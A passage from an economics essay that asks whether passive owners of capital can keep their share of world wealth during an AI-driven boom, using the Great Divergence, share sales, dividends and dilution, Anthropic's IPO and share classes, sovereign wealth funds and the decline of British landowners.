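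A preference for consumption probably explains very little of the Great Divergence. In the standard growth model, a country that saves less ends up with a lower income per head but does not grow more slowly forever, because labour limits how much capital it can use. If capital receives 30 percent of income, long-run income per head is proportional to the saving rate raised to the power 3/7, so halving the saving rate lowers income by about a quarter. A halving of China's saving rate relative to everyone else's would account for only 0.2 of the 1.8 points. To explain the whole fivefold fall in China's relative income per head, its saving rate would need to have fallen more than fortyfold relative to the rest of the world's. People living on $600 a year also had little to save, whatever their preferences.

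### Countries and private owners

Anna's case is therefore quite different from China's, because she falls behind Bruno only by spending, while China fell behind mainly because other countries had found better ways to produce things. The Great Divergence more closely resembles the case where Bruno can invest in the leading economy and Anna can't. It supports the claim that a small gap can take away most of a large share if it lasts long enough. But the 1.8 percent is not evidence of how much rich people would consume in a boom.

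Output shares also don't show who owned what. A railway in India counted towards Indian output even if its shareholders lived in London. Much of the growth in American output came from the work of immigrants and their children, so the share of world wealth held by the families who owned the country's farms and businesses in 1820 did not rise as fast as the country's share of output. In Britain, the landed aristocracy lost ground even as the country became an industrial power.

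Most Chinese people in 1820 depended on local land and their own labor, and could not exchange either for a share of a cotton mill in Manchester. Anna is in a much better position if she owns assets she can sell.

### How reliable the figures are

Historians disagree about when the divergence began. Maddison thinks Western Europe's income per head caught up with China's in the fourteenth century and was twice as high by 1820. Pomeranz thinks the most advanced parts of China were still comparable to the most advanced parts of Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Part of the disagreement is about which regions to compare. Maddison accepts that the lower Yangtze, which had about 18 percent of China's people, was richer than the rest of the country. He roughly estimates its income in 1750 at $870 per head, compared with $1,080 in Western Europe and more than $1,400 in Britain.

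Broadberry (2021), in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, compares regions of similar size and dates the divergence to around 1700. He traces its origins to the period after the Black Death of the fourteenth century. Other parts of Europe and Asia also had spells of growth, but long declines followed. Britain and the Netherlands avoided these, so they kept most of their gains.

The early income estimates are rough. Broadberry describes many of Maddison's figures for the years before 1870 as guesswork, which Maddison admitted. Maddison also started from a comparison of countries' incomes in 1990 and worked backwards using their growth rates, so errors in those rates add up the further back he went. *Rebasing ‘Maddison’* (Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues, 2018) reports that newer comparisons of past incomes often give very different results. Estimates differ even for Britain and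 the United States. Maddison puts British income per head in 1820 at 36 percent above the American level, while the economist Leandro Prados puts it 3.5 percent below.

The researchers who continue Maddison's work have tested other methods. For the 2023 revision of the data, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) keeps the 1990 comparison as the basis for early incomes and adds a 2011 comparison for recent decades and a 1909 comparison of American and British incomes. The revision still shows world growth speeding up only after 1820. Average income per head rose by 1,271 percent over the next two centuries, or about 1.3 percent a year.

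Newer research changes China's path. In an earlier chapter for the OECD, Bolt and van Zanden report that two independent teams found a fall of about a third in Chinese income per head during the eighteenth century. If Maddison's figure for 1820 is right, China's share of world GDP in 1700 would be about 30 percent instead of 22, and would hardly have risen by 1820. The fall would also mean that much of China's relative decline in living standards came before the Opium Wars. Revised data also show slower growth since 1952 than the official statistics, which implies that China was richer in the 1950s than Maddison thought.

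None of this changes the growth gap much, because any error is spread over 130 years. If China's output in 1950 was 50 percent higher than in Maddison's table, the gap after 1820 was 1.5 percent a year instead of 1.8. If Maddison instead underestimated China in 1820, and its people were as rich as Western Europeans, China would have produced half of the world's output that year. The gap would then have been 2.3 percent a year, still less than half of Anna's 5 percent.

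### The recovery after 1950

Countries that had lost ground could regain it much faster than they had lost it. Japan's economy grew by 9.3 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, and its share of world output rose from 3.0 to 7.8 percent. China's share rose from 4.6 percent in 1973 to 12.3 percent in 2001. Its economy outgrew the rest of the world by 3.8 percent a year over those 28 years, twice the rate at which it had fallen behind. India kept losing share until 1973 and then began to recover.

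These countries had plenty of workers producing far less than they could, and they imported equipment and copied methods that already worked. Trammell and Patel point out that this requires suitable institutions and education. Africa's share of world output fell from 3.8 to 3.3 percent between 1950 and 2001, even though its share of the world's population rose from 9 to 13 percent.

Their expectation that full automation will slow or end this kind of growth draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. A poor country would lose its main way of catching up, though it would not fall further behind as China did after 1820. Some countries might still attract capital for reasons other than their workforce. American firms, for example, are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil there.

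Poor countries could also lose ground while automation is spreading. Coefficient Giving's *Catchup growth technical note* models this by assuming that businesses automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. As machines get cheaper, low-wage countries therefore automate each task later. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where the same work pays a tenth as much automates it about ten years later.

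Even if the poor country eventually automates just as much, the delay leaves it further behind. Suppose growth in the leading countries rises from 3 to 30 percent a year, and the follower's growth rises in exactly the same way ten years later. The logarithm of the follower's output relative to the leaders' then falls by

10 × (0.30 − 0.03) = 2.7

This is more than China lost between 1820 and 1950. The follower's output relative to the leaders would fall to about a fifteenth of its original level and stay there once they were all growing at the same rate.

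People who expect AI to spread quickly can reply that the delay may be much shorter. Software crosses borders more easily than factories do, and AI systems could provide the engineers and managers that poor countries lack. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It cites a Microsoft estimate that the best American model is only 11 months ahead of the best one from Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the top 200. It also notes that many developing countries skipped landlines for mobile phones, and suggests that something similar could happen with AI. With a delay of 11 months instead of ten years, the follower in the example would lose only 22 percent of its relative output.

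But a country that can train a good model may still be years behind in building robots and power stations. Access is also very uneven. According to the Council, middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, and low-income countries for less than 1 percent. Even if the technology spread quickly, local owners would gain less from it if foreigners owned most of the machines. The country's share of world output could then recover while its people's share of world wealth did not.

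### The White House report of January 2026

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, begins its report with the Great Divergence and asks whether AI could cause a second one. Its answer relies more on current data about AI than on history. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. The United States had about 74 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, as estimated from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 percent of the total. The Council ranks the United States first on most measures, followed by China and then the European Union.

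The report is also an argument for the Trump administration's policies, including deregulation and faster construction of data centres, so its choice of comparisons deserves some caution. For instance, the figures for private investment make China look weaker than it is because they leave out its public spending on AI, which was $56 billion in 2025 according to the same report.

The Council uses output shares most directly when it discusses the European Union, whose share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. That implies a growth gap with the rest of the world of 1.8 percent a year, the same as China's between 1820 and 1950. But Europeans became much richer in those years, and a large part of the fall came from the recovery of countries like China. The Council acknowledges the growth of emerging markets, but adds that Germany and many other EU countries have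 also grown more slowly than other rich economies.

Under most of the forecasts in the report, there would not be another Great Divergence. They range from a gain in the level of GDP of about 1 percent to 45 percent after ten years. If the United States gained the full 45 percent and no other country gained anything, its share of world output would rise from about 25 to 33 percent. That is a large change for one decade, but measured by the odds, it is smaller than the rise in the US share from 9 to 19 percent between 1870 and 1913.

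These forecasts assume that AI can replace only part of human labour. The Council also cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do everything people do and the economy grows by at least 45 percent a year, but its report mostly leaves this possibility out. If one group of countries grew at that rate and the rest continued at 3 percent, the rest would lose as much ground in seven years as China lost in 130.

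## Keeping pace by holding shares in growing firms

Unlike most people in China in 1820, Anna can buy shares in the firms that build and run the machines. If she does, most of her saving will happen without her having to decide anything. Suppose she owns 1 percent of a firm worth $10 billion. Over a year the firm earns $3 billion and spends all of it on new machines. The firm is now worth $13 billion, so her 1 percent stake has grown from $100 million to $130 million.

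The extra $30 million was her income, which the firm's managers reinvested for her. Economists call earnings that a firm keeps retained earnings. Her fraction of the firm changes only if she buys or sells shares or the total number of shares changes. New shares don't make her poorer if the firm sells them at a fair price. If a $10 billion firm raises another $1 billion from new investors, her 1 percent becomes 0.91 percent of a firm worth $11 billion, which is still $100 million.

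### Selling 2 percent a year

If the firm pays her nothing, Anna has to sell shares in order to spend. Let her sell 2 percent of her remaining holding every year while the firm grows at rate g. After t years her fraction of the firm is

1 percent × e^(−0.02t)

and her yearly spending is

$2 million × e^((g − 0.02)t)

The growth rate appears only in the second formula. (The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is given.)

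| Firm's growth per year | Anna's fraction after 10 years | Value of her stake | Her yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.82 percent | $223 million | $4.5 million |
| 30 percent | 0.82 percent | $1.6 billion | $33 million |
| 100 percent | 0.82 percent | $1.8 trillion | $36 billion |

Selling shares this way amounts to spending a fixed fraction of wealth. Her fraction of the firm halves in 35 years at any growth rate. If Bruno started with the same stake and never sold, her share of their combined holding would take 110 years to fall from 50 to 10 percent. In the last row, the firm is worth $220 trillion after ten years, more than half of Davidson's estimate of the value of all the world's capital today, so the boom would probably end long before her sales had reduced her share of it much.

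If she wants only $2 million a year, she can sell fewer shares each year as the price rises. As with fixed spending earlier, she then sells only a limited part of her holding in total, a fifth if the firm grows at 10 percent and a fiftieth if it grows at 100 percent.

Anna's share sales don't take any machines away from the firm. Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO* that when shares in the AI company Anthropic traded on their second day, in November 2026, the trades were between investors and did not change how much the company had raised. But Anna's spending still uses up output that could have become machines somewhere in the economy.

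### Dividends and buybacks

A firm can also give money to its shareholders by paying a dividend or by buying back some of its shares and cancelling them. A buyback leaves everyone who didn't sell with a larger fraction of the firm. The table compares three firms that all earn a return of 30 percent. In each case Anna spends 2 percent of her wealth a year.

| What the firm does | What Anna does | Firm's growth | Her fraction of the firm | Growth of her wealth |
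|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its earnings | Sells 2 percent of her shares | 30 percent | Falls by 2 percent a year | 28 percent |
| Pays 2 percent of its value in dividends | Spends the dividends | 28 percent | Constant | 28 percent |
| Uses 2 percent of its value for buybacks | Sells 2 percent of her shares | 28 percent | Constant | 28 percent |

Bruno's wealth grows at 30 percent whichever firm he owns, because he buys more shares with his dividends and doesn't sell during a buyback. Anna therefore falls behind him by 2 percentage points a year in all three cases, even in the two where her fraction of the firm never changes. The payout worked out earlier, the return minus the growth rate, keeps her share of the whole economy's wealth constant.

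Someone who never thinks about saving would fare differently depending on which of the three firms she held. If she spends her dividends and leaves her capital gains alone, much as the Norwegian households did, the firm's payout determines her consumption rate. If the firm paid out nothing, she would keep up with Bruno without deciding to save.

A fast-growing firm may want more money than it earns. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale alongside it, according to Zinner.

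### Who owns the shares

According to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of public stock in 2023, the next 9 percent owned 39 percent, the next 40 percent owned 6 percent, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no stock.

Newer figures are slightly less lopsided. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) now puts the holdings of households between the median and the top tenth at 12 percent of the total for 2023, twice the older figure, and 11.6 percent for early 2026. An earlier release put the top 1 percent's share at 49 percent in late 2023. The poorer half still has only 1.1 percent. These figures probably understate what the middle owns because they leave out retirement accounts, as Liverance (2026) notes of a similar figure for the top tenth in *$1 Million in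 Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5*.

The group just above the middle had 17 percent in 1989. By the log-odds formula, it has lost ground to other shareholders at about 1.3 percent a year since then. The households in the group have changed, so the decline doesn't track particular families selling their shares. Still, it shows that a group's share of the stock market can shrink even when anyone can invest.

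The richest 1 percent owned $28.3 trillion of shares in the third quarter of 2025, and the next 9 percent owned $20.9 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Together with the percentages above, these figures imply a total of about $56 trillion. The richest thousandth had $13.3 trillion, or about $100 million per household in a country of roughly 134 million households, which makes Anna an average member of that group. A household in the poorer half has about $9,000 in shares.

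A household with a small stake in growing firms still has only a small stake if it keeps its shares, and many households would have to sell theirs. A household that has lost its wages and needs $40,000 a year would need shares worth $400,000 to cover that indefinitely at a return of 10 percent, $133,000 at 30 percent, or $40,000 at 100 percent. If it has $9,000, it runs out after about three months, and a return of 100 percent instead of 30 percent makes the money last only about a week longer.

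Many of these households own a home, and real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. But Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost uniquely ill-suited to a boom in automation, because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy, and very rich people won't compete to buy it. An owner could sell the house and buy shares, but she would then have to rent, and if millions of owners tried this they would find few buyers.

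### Firms that small investors can't buy

Even a household with enough shares may not own the right ones. Trammell and Patel report that private firms, whose shares don't trade on a stock exchange, held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. They expect the rise to continue. More and more of a firm's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge, and explaining it to them would reveal it to competitors. Small investors can't send experts to evaluate the technology, as large investors can, so they will pay less for the same share, which gives the firm a reason to stay private.

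Young firms also do much of their fastest growing before they go public, partly by taking customers from older firms. Suppose private firms start with 19 percent of corporate capital and grow at 40 percent a year while public firms grow at 30 percent. After 14.5 years, private firms hold half of all corporate capital. Someone who owned part of every public firm and never sold would have lost 38 percent of her share of the total.

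An extremely unequal world might make this worse. Firms accept the cost of a public listing because it lets them raise money from many more people. If a few owners had nearly all the wealth, Trammell and Patel write, not many firms would list "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

When they wrote this in December 2025, their example of a closed company was Elon Musk's xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in and an American worker's retirement account could not. Access has widened somewhat since then. Musk's space company SpaceX, which presented itself to investors as an AI company too, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, at a price that valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading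 on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the offered shares for small investors. Index funds, which buy shares in every large public company, should in time bring Anthropic into ordinary retirement accounts.

People who can buy shares in a growing firm may still get worse terms than other investors. Investors who got shares in Anthropic's offering paid $83 a share, but the first public trade was at $111.50, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. By the end of the next day, anyone who bought at that first trading price had lost 20 percent, while those who had paid the offer price were still 7 percent ahead. Small investors also had no chance to own the company directly while its value grew from nothing to more than a trillion dollars.

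OpenAI is still private. When it filed confidential paperwork for a listing in June 2026, it said it might wait because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December the company had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both the amount and the valuation because investors showed less interest than it had hoped. That is some evidence against the view that the very rich can supply all the money AI companies want. As long as the companies need more than private investors will give them, they have a reason to sell shares to the public.

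Trammell and Patel suggest that governments could further encourage firms to go public by taxing private firms more heavily than public ones or by easing the rules for public firms. Governments could also let banks invest ordinary savings more freely, so that small savers, by pooling their money, earn what large investors do. Taxpayers would then carry more of the risk, because they back bank deposit insurance.

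### Funds that hold shares for everyone

People who own no shares can keep pace this way only if someone gives them some. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare several ways for a government to share out the gains from AI. Under a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of capital that the state owns, such as Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend, or Norway's, which helps pay for public services. Under universal basic capital, people receive assets of their own, such as shares in an index fund, and live off the income.

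| Arrangement | Who decides how much to spend | What prevents people from selling the capital | Access to private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| An index fund that a person buys | The owner | Nothing | Very little |
| Universal basic capital | The owner | The law, if it limits sales | Depends on what the government hands out |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government | Citizens have nothing to sell | Good, if the fund is large |

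The limits on selling matter more than they may seem to. If the American government took a tenth of all the shares that households own and divided them equally, each household would get about $42,000 worth. At a return of 30 percent, a household could spend $12,600 a year without running down its capital. But its stake would stay at $42,000 while Bruno's grew by 30 percent a year, so it would lose ground to him as fast as anyone who saves nothing. If the law instead let people sell only 2 percent of their shares a year, they would fall behind him very slowly, but they would have only $840 to spend in the first year, and that amount would take nearly ten years to reach $12,600.

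A grant of this size therefore can't both support people and preserve their share, at least in the first decade. A government could pay a basic income during those years and let the shares grow untouched. It would probably also have to stop people from borrowing against the shares. Trammell and Ho mention a similar ban on borrowing against future basic income, and compare it to the American ban on borrowing against future Social Security payments.

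Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of giving people cash and letting them buy shares if they want to. First, people who are used to living on wages might save too little. Second, widespread ownership might protect everyone from a few owners with too much power, much as the American Founders argued that widespread gun ownership would protect even people without guns. Third, a large fund could do some things more cheaply than millions of small investors. If only large investors can get into private firms, a sovereign wealth fund might be the best way for ordinary people to own a part of them.

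Another advantage of a fund over a basic income paid out of taxes is that the fund keeps receiving dividends if a firm moves abroad. But a basic income set at a fixed percentage of GDP would grow as fast as the economy, without anyone having to save, for as long as the government kept paying it. Skeptics point out that the government would be supporting citizens whose work it no longer needed. Trammell and Ho think this distrust may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour is worth little on the market, above all the elderly.

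A sovereign wealth fund relies on politicians too, because they decide how much it pays out. Norway's fund could keep pace with Bruno only if voters let it grow thousands of times larger without demanding to spend much of it.

### Owning without controlling

Shares traditionally come with votes, so a person who kept her fraction of a firm also kept her say in it. Anthropic's October 2026 filing separates ownership from voting power. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of stock.

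| Class | Who has it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and also the founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent in total |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1 percent on almost everything |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

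According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. A person who buys 1 percent of the company gets 1 percent of whatever it pays out and almost no power. A sovereign wealth fund or a universal basic capital scheme that bought the same shares would be in the same position, however many citizens it represented.

Control of Anthropic also doesn't depend on staying rich. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that one who gave away 98 percent would still have a say over the controlling vote. That vote lapses only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. If Anna had founded a firm on these terms, she could sell nearly all her shares, spend the money on string quartets, and lose most of her wealth share without losing her influence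 over the firm. Bruno could buy every share she sold and still not outvote her and her co-founders. Such terms weaken the link between wealth and power, so founders have less reason to worry about a falling wealth share, but everyone else may get no power even from a constant one.

So far, shareholders with fewer votes don't seem to have lost money as a result. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that American technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The difference may well come from investors accepting such terms only from the most promising companies. We also can't infer much from it about what founders would do if they no longer needed outside money. Whoever controls a firm decides whether it keeps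 its earnings, pays them out or issues new shares, and therefore whether a passive shareholder keeps pace.

Trammell and Ho propose an extreme form of control, which they call kill switches. Every citizen would own particular machines and have a device that could shut them down, much as workers can withdraw their labour in a strike. This would give citizens much more power than an ordinary share does. Trammell and Ho admit that the proposal sounds cartoonish and would be very dangerous if done badly.

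### When shares would be enough

The best argument for holding equity is that the owner has to do so little. Anna doesn't have to be patient, as long as she sells slowly. If she sells 2 percent of her holding each year, a boom would have to last about 35 years to halve her fraction of the firms she owns.

She also doesn't have to guess which AI company will win. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of a new technology have usually earned only a small part of the profits from it. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded the goods they carried, and an index fund includes firms like theirs too. It also isn't obviously too late to buy. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic is worth less than half a percent of world capital, using Davidson's figure of $400 trillion. If AI companies end up owning most of the world's machines, nearly all of their growth relative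 to everyone else is still ahead.

An owner can keep pace by holding shares only if she can buy into the fastest-growing firms and the people who control them treat her shares like their own. Courts would also have to enforce her claim even when it was worth more than a country. She could still lose ground to newcomers, dilution and fees, however little she spent.

She also has to own enough to live on before her wages stop. A household with $9,000 in shares doesn't own enough, but it could get there if a basic income covered its expenses while the shares grew. To support spending of $40,000 a year, the shares would have to be left untouched for 38 years at a return of 10 percent, nine years at 30 percent, or eighteen months at 100 percent.

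## How owners lose share without consuming

Bruno spends nothing, but his share of the world's wealth can still shrink. Suppose he owns a slice of every existing company, and someone with no money starts a new one that grows to be worth a trillion dollars. Unless Bruno invested early, total wealth has grown faster than his. If Anna holds the same assets, her share shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of her wealth to his stays the same while both lose ground to the founder.

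In May 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge used this kind of leakage to argue that people can't stay in charge of an automated economy just by owning its capital. His main example is the landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. The new industries needed enormous investments, so landowners were very well placed to profit, yet within a century or two they had become relatively unimportant.

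Owners can lose share without consuming when the most valuable kind of capital changes. During industrialization, factories and railways earned more than farmland, which had a known yield but could barely be expanded, and people could keep building them. Industrialists who started with little therefore overtook families who had owned land for centuries. AI may similarly create kinds of capital that hardly exist yet.

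A landowner could have avoided losing share by owning a piece of everything, as index funds try to do today, but Millidge doubts that anyone can. An index holds companies that have already succeeded, while much of the growth in a technological revolution comes from firms that are new, small or closed to outside investors. Some of these firms need so little outside money that their founders never have to sell much of their stake.

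Owners also can't charge people the full value of what they provide. Suppose a field earns a farmer £100 a year after all costs except rent. Everyone knows roughly what fields yield, so the landlord can charge nearly £100. A mill on the same field would earn £1,000, but the landlord doesn't know this and has to compete with neighbours who own similar fields. The mill owner rents the field for £150 and keeps £850. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way, because human owners would understand the agents' businesses too poorly to charge what the agents could pay.

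### The arithmetic of leakage

In Millidge's version, existing owners lose a fixed fraction ℓ of all wealth to newcomers in each round of growth. The newcomers then count as existing owners and suffer the same loss in the next round. After n rounds, the original owners' share is

(1 − ℓ)ⁿ

times what it was. Losing 1 percent a round halves their share in 69 rounds. After 30 rounds, they still have 74 percent of their starting share if they lose 1 percent each time, but only 4 percent of it if they lose 10 percent, and about a billionth if they lose half. Millidge thinks existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value.

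A round has no fixed length, so these figures don't give a date. To get one, let ℓ be the fraction of *new* wealth that goes to newcomers, and let total wealth grow at rate g. The original owners' wealth then grows at (1 − ℓ)g, and after t years their share is

e^(−ℓgt)

times what it was. The table shows how long it takes to fall to a tenth. The worked examples in this section are original calculations unless a source is given.

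| Part of new wealth that leaks | Growth of 3 percent | Growth of 30 percent | Growth of 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 7,700 years | 770 years | 230 years |
| 10 percent | 770 years | 77 years | 23 years |
| 50 percent | 154 years | 15 years | 4.6 years |

Faster growth speeds up leakage from new wealth because there is more new wealth each year. The original owners' loss of share therefore depends on how many times total wealth has multiplied. If a tenth of new wealth leaks, their share halves by the time the world is a thousand times richer, whether that takes seven years or two centuries.

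Fees paid to someone else also reduce an owner's share. Suppose Anna and Bruno earn the same return before fees and consume nothing, but only Anna pays a fund manager. Her wealth then grows more slowly than Bruno's, so she loses share relative to him.

| What Anna pays | Growth gap at a 10 percent return | Fall from 50 to 10 percent | Growth gap at a 100 percent return | Fall from 50 to 10 percent |
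|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of her assets a year | 1 percent | 220 years | 1 percent | 220 years |
| 20 percent of her profits | 2 percent | 110 years | 20 percent | 11 years |

At a return of 10 percent, the charge on profits costs the owner twice as much as the fee on assets, and at 100 percent it costs 20 times as much. The charge on profits is like spending a fraction of income, while the fee on assets is like spending a fraction of wealth.

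Competition might remove most of this charge. If Anna's AI system can choose investments as well as any fund manager, she has no reason to pay a fifth of her profits for advice. But a manager who controls access to a closed company can still demand part of the gains.

### Dilution in a century of stock markets

Bernstein and Arnott's *Earnings Growth* (2003) provides the best-known evidence that growth bypasses existing shareholders. It compares economic growth with growth in dividends per share in 16 countries during the twentieth century. All figures in the table are yearly averages after inflation.

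| Countries | GDP growth | Growth of dividends per share | Total return on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 2.8 percent | −0.5 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Nine that suffered heavy war damage | 2.7 percent | −1.4 percent | 4.0 percent |
| The other seven | 3.0 percent | 0.7 percent | 6.4 percent |
| United States (one of the seven) | 3.3 percent | 0.6 percent | 6.7 percent |

Dividends per share grew more slowly than the economy in every country, though only slightly in Sweden. As a second test, Bernstein and Arnott compared the total value of the American stock market with an index of share prices. Between the end of 1925 and 2001, the ratio of total value to the index rose to about five and a half times its starting level, which means that companies on balance issued 2.3 percent more shares each year.

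The war-damaged countries recovered quickly, but they did so by raising new capital, and the old shareholders got little of the benefit. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that fast technological change could hurt existing shareholders in the same way, by making their factories obsolete. Ritter (2005), in *Economic growth and equity returns*, finds that between 1900 and 2002, countries whose income per head grew faster tended to have lower stock returns. One reason he gives is that the owners of existing corporations gain nothing from new capital and labour that go into new corporations.

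But the last column of the table is a problem for Millidge's argument. An owner like Bruno reinvests his dividends, so his wealth grows at the total return, which was higher than GDP growth in 14 of the 16 countries. The two were equal in Japan, and the return was slightly lower in Italy. At the average return, his fortune would have grown about ninefold relative to the economy over the century.

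*Drifting apart* (Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues, 2015) explains how dilution and high returns fit together. It finds a similar gap, about 2 percent a year, between growth in the total dividends of American companies and growth in dividends per share in the S&P 500 index, and traces most of it to new companies joining the index. Someone who wants to keep holding the whole market has to buy each newcomer. If she spends her dividends, she has to sell some of her old shares to do this, so her fraction of the market shrinks. Bruno can buy the newcomers with his dividends instead of selling shares.

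Bruno can do this today because most owners consume, so total wealth grows more slowly than the return on it. If owners like him held nearly everything, total wealth would grow by everyone's combined returns, including founders' windfalls. Bruno would then have no extra growth with which to catch up, and any leakage would reduce his share.

The rate of dilution also varies by country. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* (2025) finds that between 2002 and 2025, American companies in its index bought back more shares than they issued, while Chinese and Saudi companies continued to dilute their shareholders. But an index of large companies leaves out the dilution that happens before a firm joins it, when founders make most of their gains.

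### Old fortunes and new ones

Investors usually pay for new shares, so existing owners lose only on the part that founders, employees and insiders receive for less than it is worth. If this loss was half of the 2.3 percent annual dilution in Bernstein and Arnott's American data, which is a guess, it came to about 1.15 percent of existing owners' wealth a year, or roughly a third of the economy's growth rate. If they still lost a third of new wealth when the economy grew by 30 percent a year, their share would fall to a tenth of its starting level in 23 years. If they kept losing 1.15 percent of their wealth a year instead, it would take 200 years.

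In *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, Gârleanu and Panageas (2025) follow the top 200 people on the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans from each year to the next. Their wealth grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than an investment in the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested. If they spent about 2 percent of their wealth a year, their investments did as well as the market. The measured growth may be slightly too high, because it excludes anyone who fell off the list within the year.

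Newcomers joined the same list at every level. Among self-made people who joined within a five-year period, only 20.5 percent were in the bottom 50 places, while 22.6 percent were already in the top 150. If fortunes had grown gradually, nearly all newcomers would have entered near the bottom. So the old rich mostly seem to have kept up with the stock market while new people overtook them.

In an earlier model by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas (*The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns*, 2009), inventors keep adding new products, which raise total output but take customers from old ones. Existing firms own some of the new products and newly arrived entrepreneurs own the rest, so the share of output that goes to any fixed set of firms declines towards zero. Investors can't protect themselves, because the people who will found future firms aren't yet there to sell them a stake.

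Even wealthy investors find it hard to own part of every young firm. Gârleanu and Panageas compare the returns of American public pension funds over 15 years. In ordinary shares, the funds earned between 4.7 and 7.3 percent a year, enough to turn a dollar into between $2 and $2.90. In private equity and other alternative investments, they earned between 0 and 13.5 percent a year, which would leave a dollar worth between $1 and $6.70. If the funds could have bought the whole private market, their results would have been much closer together. This is good evidence for Millidge's claim about indexing, although some funds did very well because they held only part of the market.

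The danger is greater for someone who owns only a few companies. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2024) used language models in *Measuring Creative Destruction* to compare the technologies that American public companies described in their annual reports with other firms' recent patents. Companies one standard deviation more exposed to rivals' innovations had profit growth about 11 percent lower over the next year and 29 percent lower over five years. But more exposed industries showed no clear change in average productivity, only a wider spread between winners and losers. An owner who also held shares in the rivals would have recovered at least part of the loss.

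Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applies the idea to AI. In the main example, a sudden advance raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary investors, so they consume 25 percent less. They can buy public AI stocks as partial insurance, but not founders' stakes or companies that don't exist yet. If investors put the chance of such an advance at 1 percent a year, AI stocks cost about twice as much relative to their dividends as other stocks do. At that price, Anna's money buys a smaller piece of each company. Chen assumes the size of the investors' loss, however, so the model can't be used to predict how much they would actually lose.

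So far, even a newcomer as successful as Anthropic accounts for only a tiny part of the world's capital. Leakage on the scale Millidge expects would require many such companies, or a few that grew a hundred times larger.

### What happened to Britain's landowners

The figures for British land seem to fit Millidge's story well. Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two-thirds of the country's capital at the start of the eighteenth century and makes up less than 2 percent today. By the log-odds formula, farmland lost ground to all other capital at about 1.5 percent a year for three centuries, almost as fast as China lost ground to the rest of the world after 1820.

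But a family didn't have to keep all its money in farmland. Piketty puts the usual return on land in that period at 4 to 5 percent a year. A family that invested about a third of its rents in canals, railways and other new capital would have roughly kept pace with the growth of British wealth, before taxes. Many landowners instead spent their rents on houses, servants and daughters' dowries. Behaving like Anna in this way could be enough to explain their decline, even without any leakage to industrialists.

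Taxes on large estates also took a good deal from British landowners in the twentieth century, and revolutions and land reforms took far more from landowners in other countries. Some British families remain very rich, especially those whose fields became part of London. People tend to remember these families and forget the ones who sold their land, so the families who stayed rich are poor evidence that the average landowner kept his relative position.

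The history of aristocrats is good evidence that holding only the old kind of capital is risky, but much weaker evidence that an owner who saves and diversifies must lose share, because few aristocrats tried to do both.

### Who would own the newcomers

Trammell and Patel accept that new fortunes have kept old ones from compounding without limit. Founders and early employees own much of a young firm, so the largest investors of the past don't get all of its growth. But they expect this "wealth churn" to end once entrepreneurs are themselves capital that people can own and leave to their heirs.

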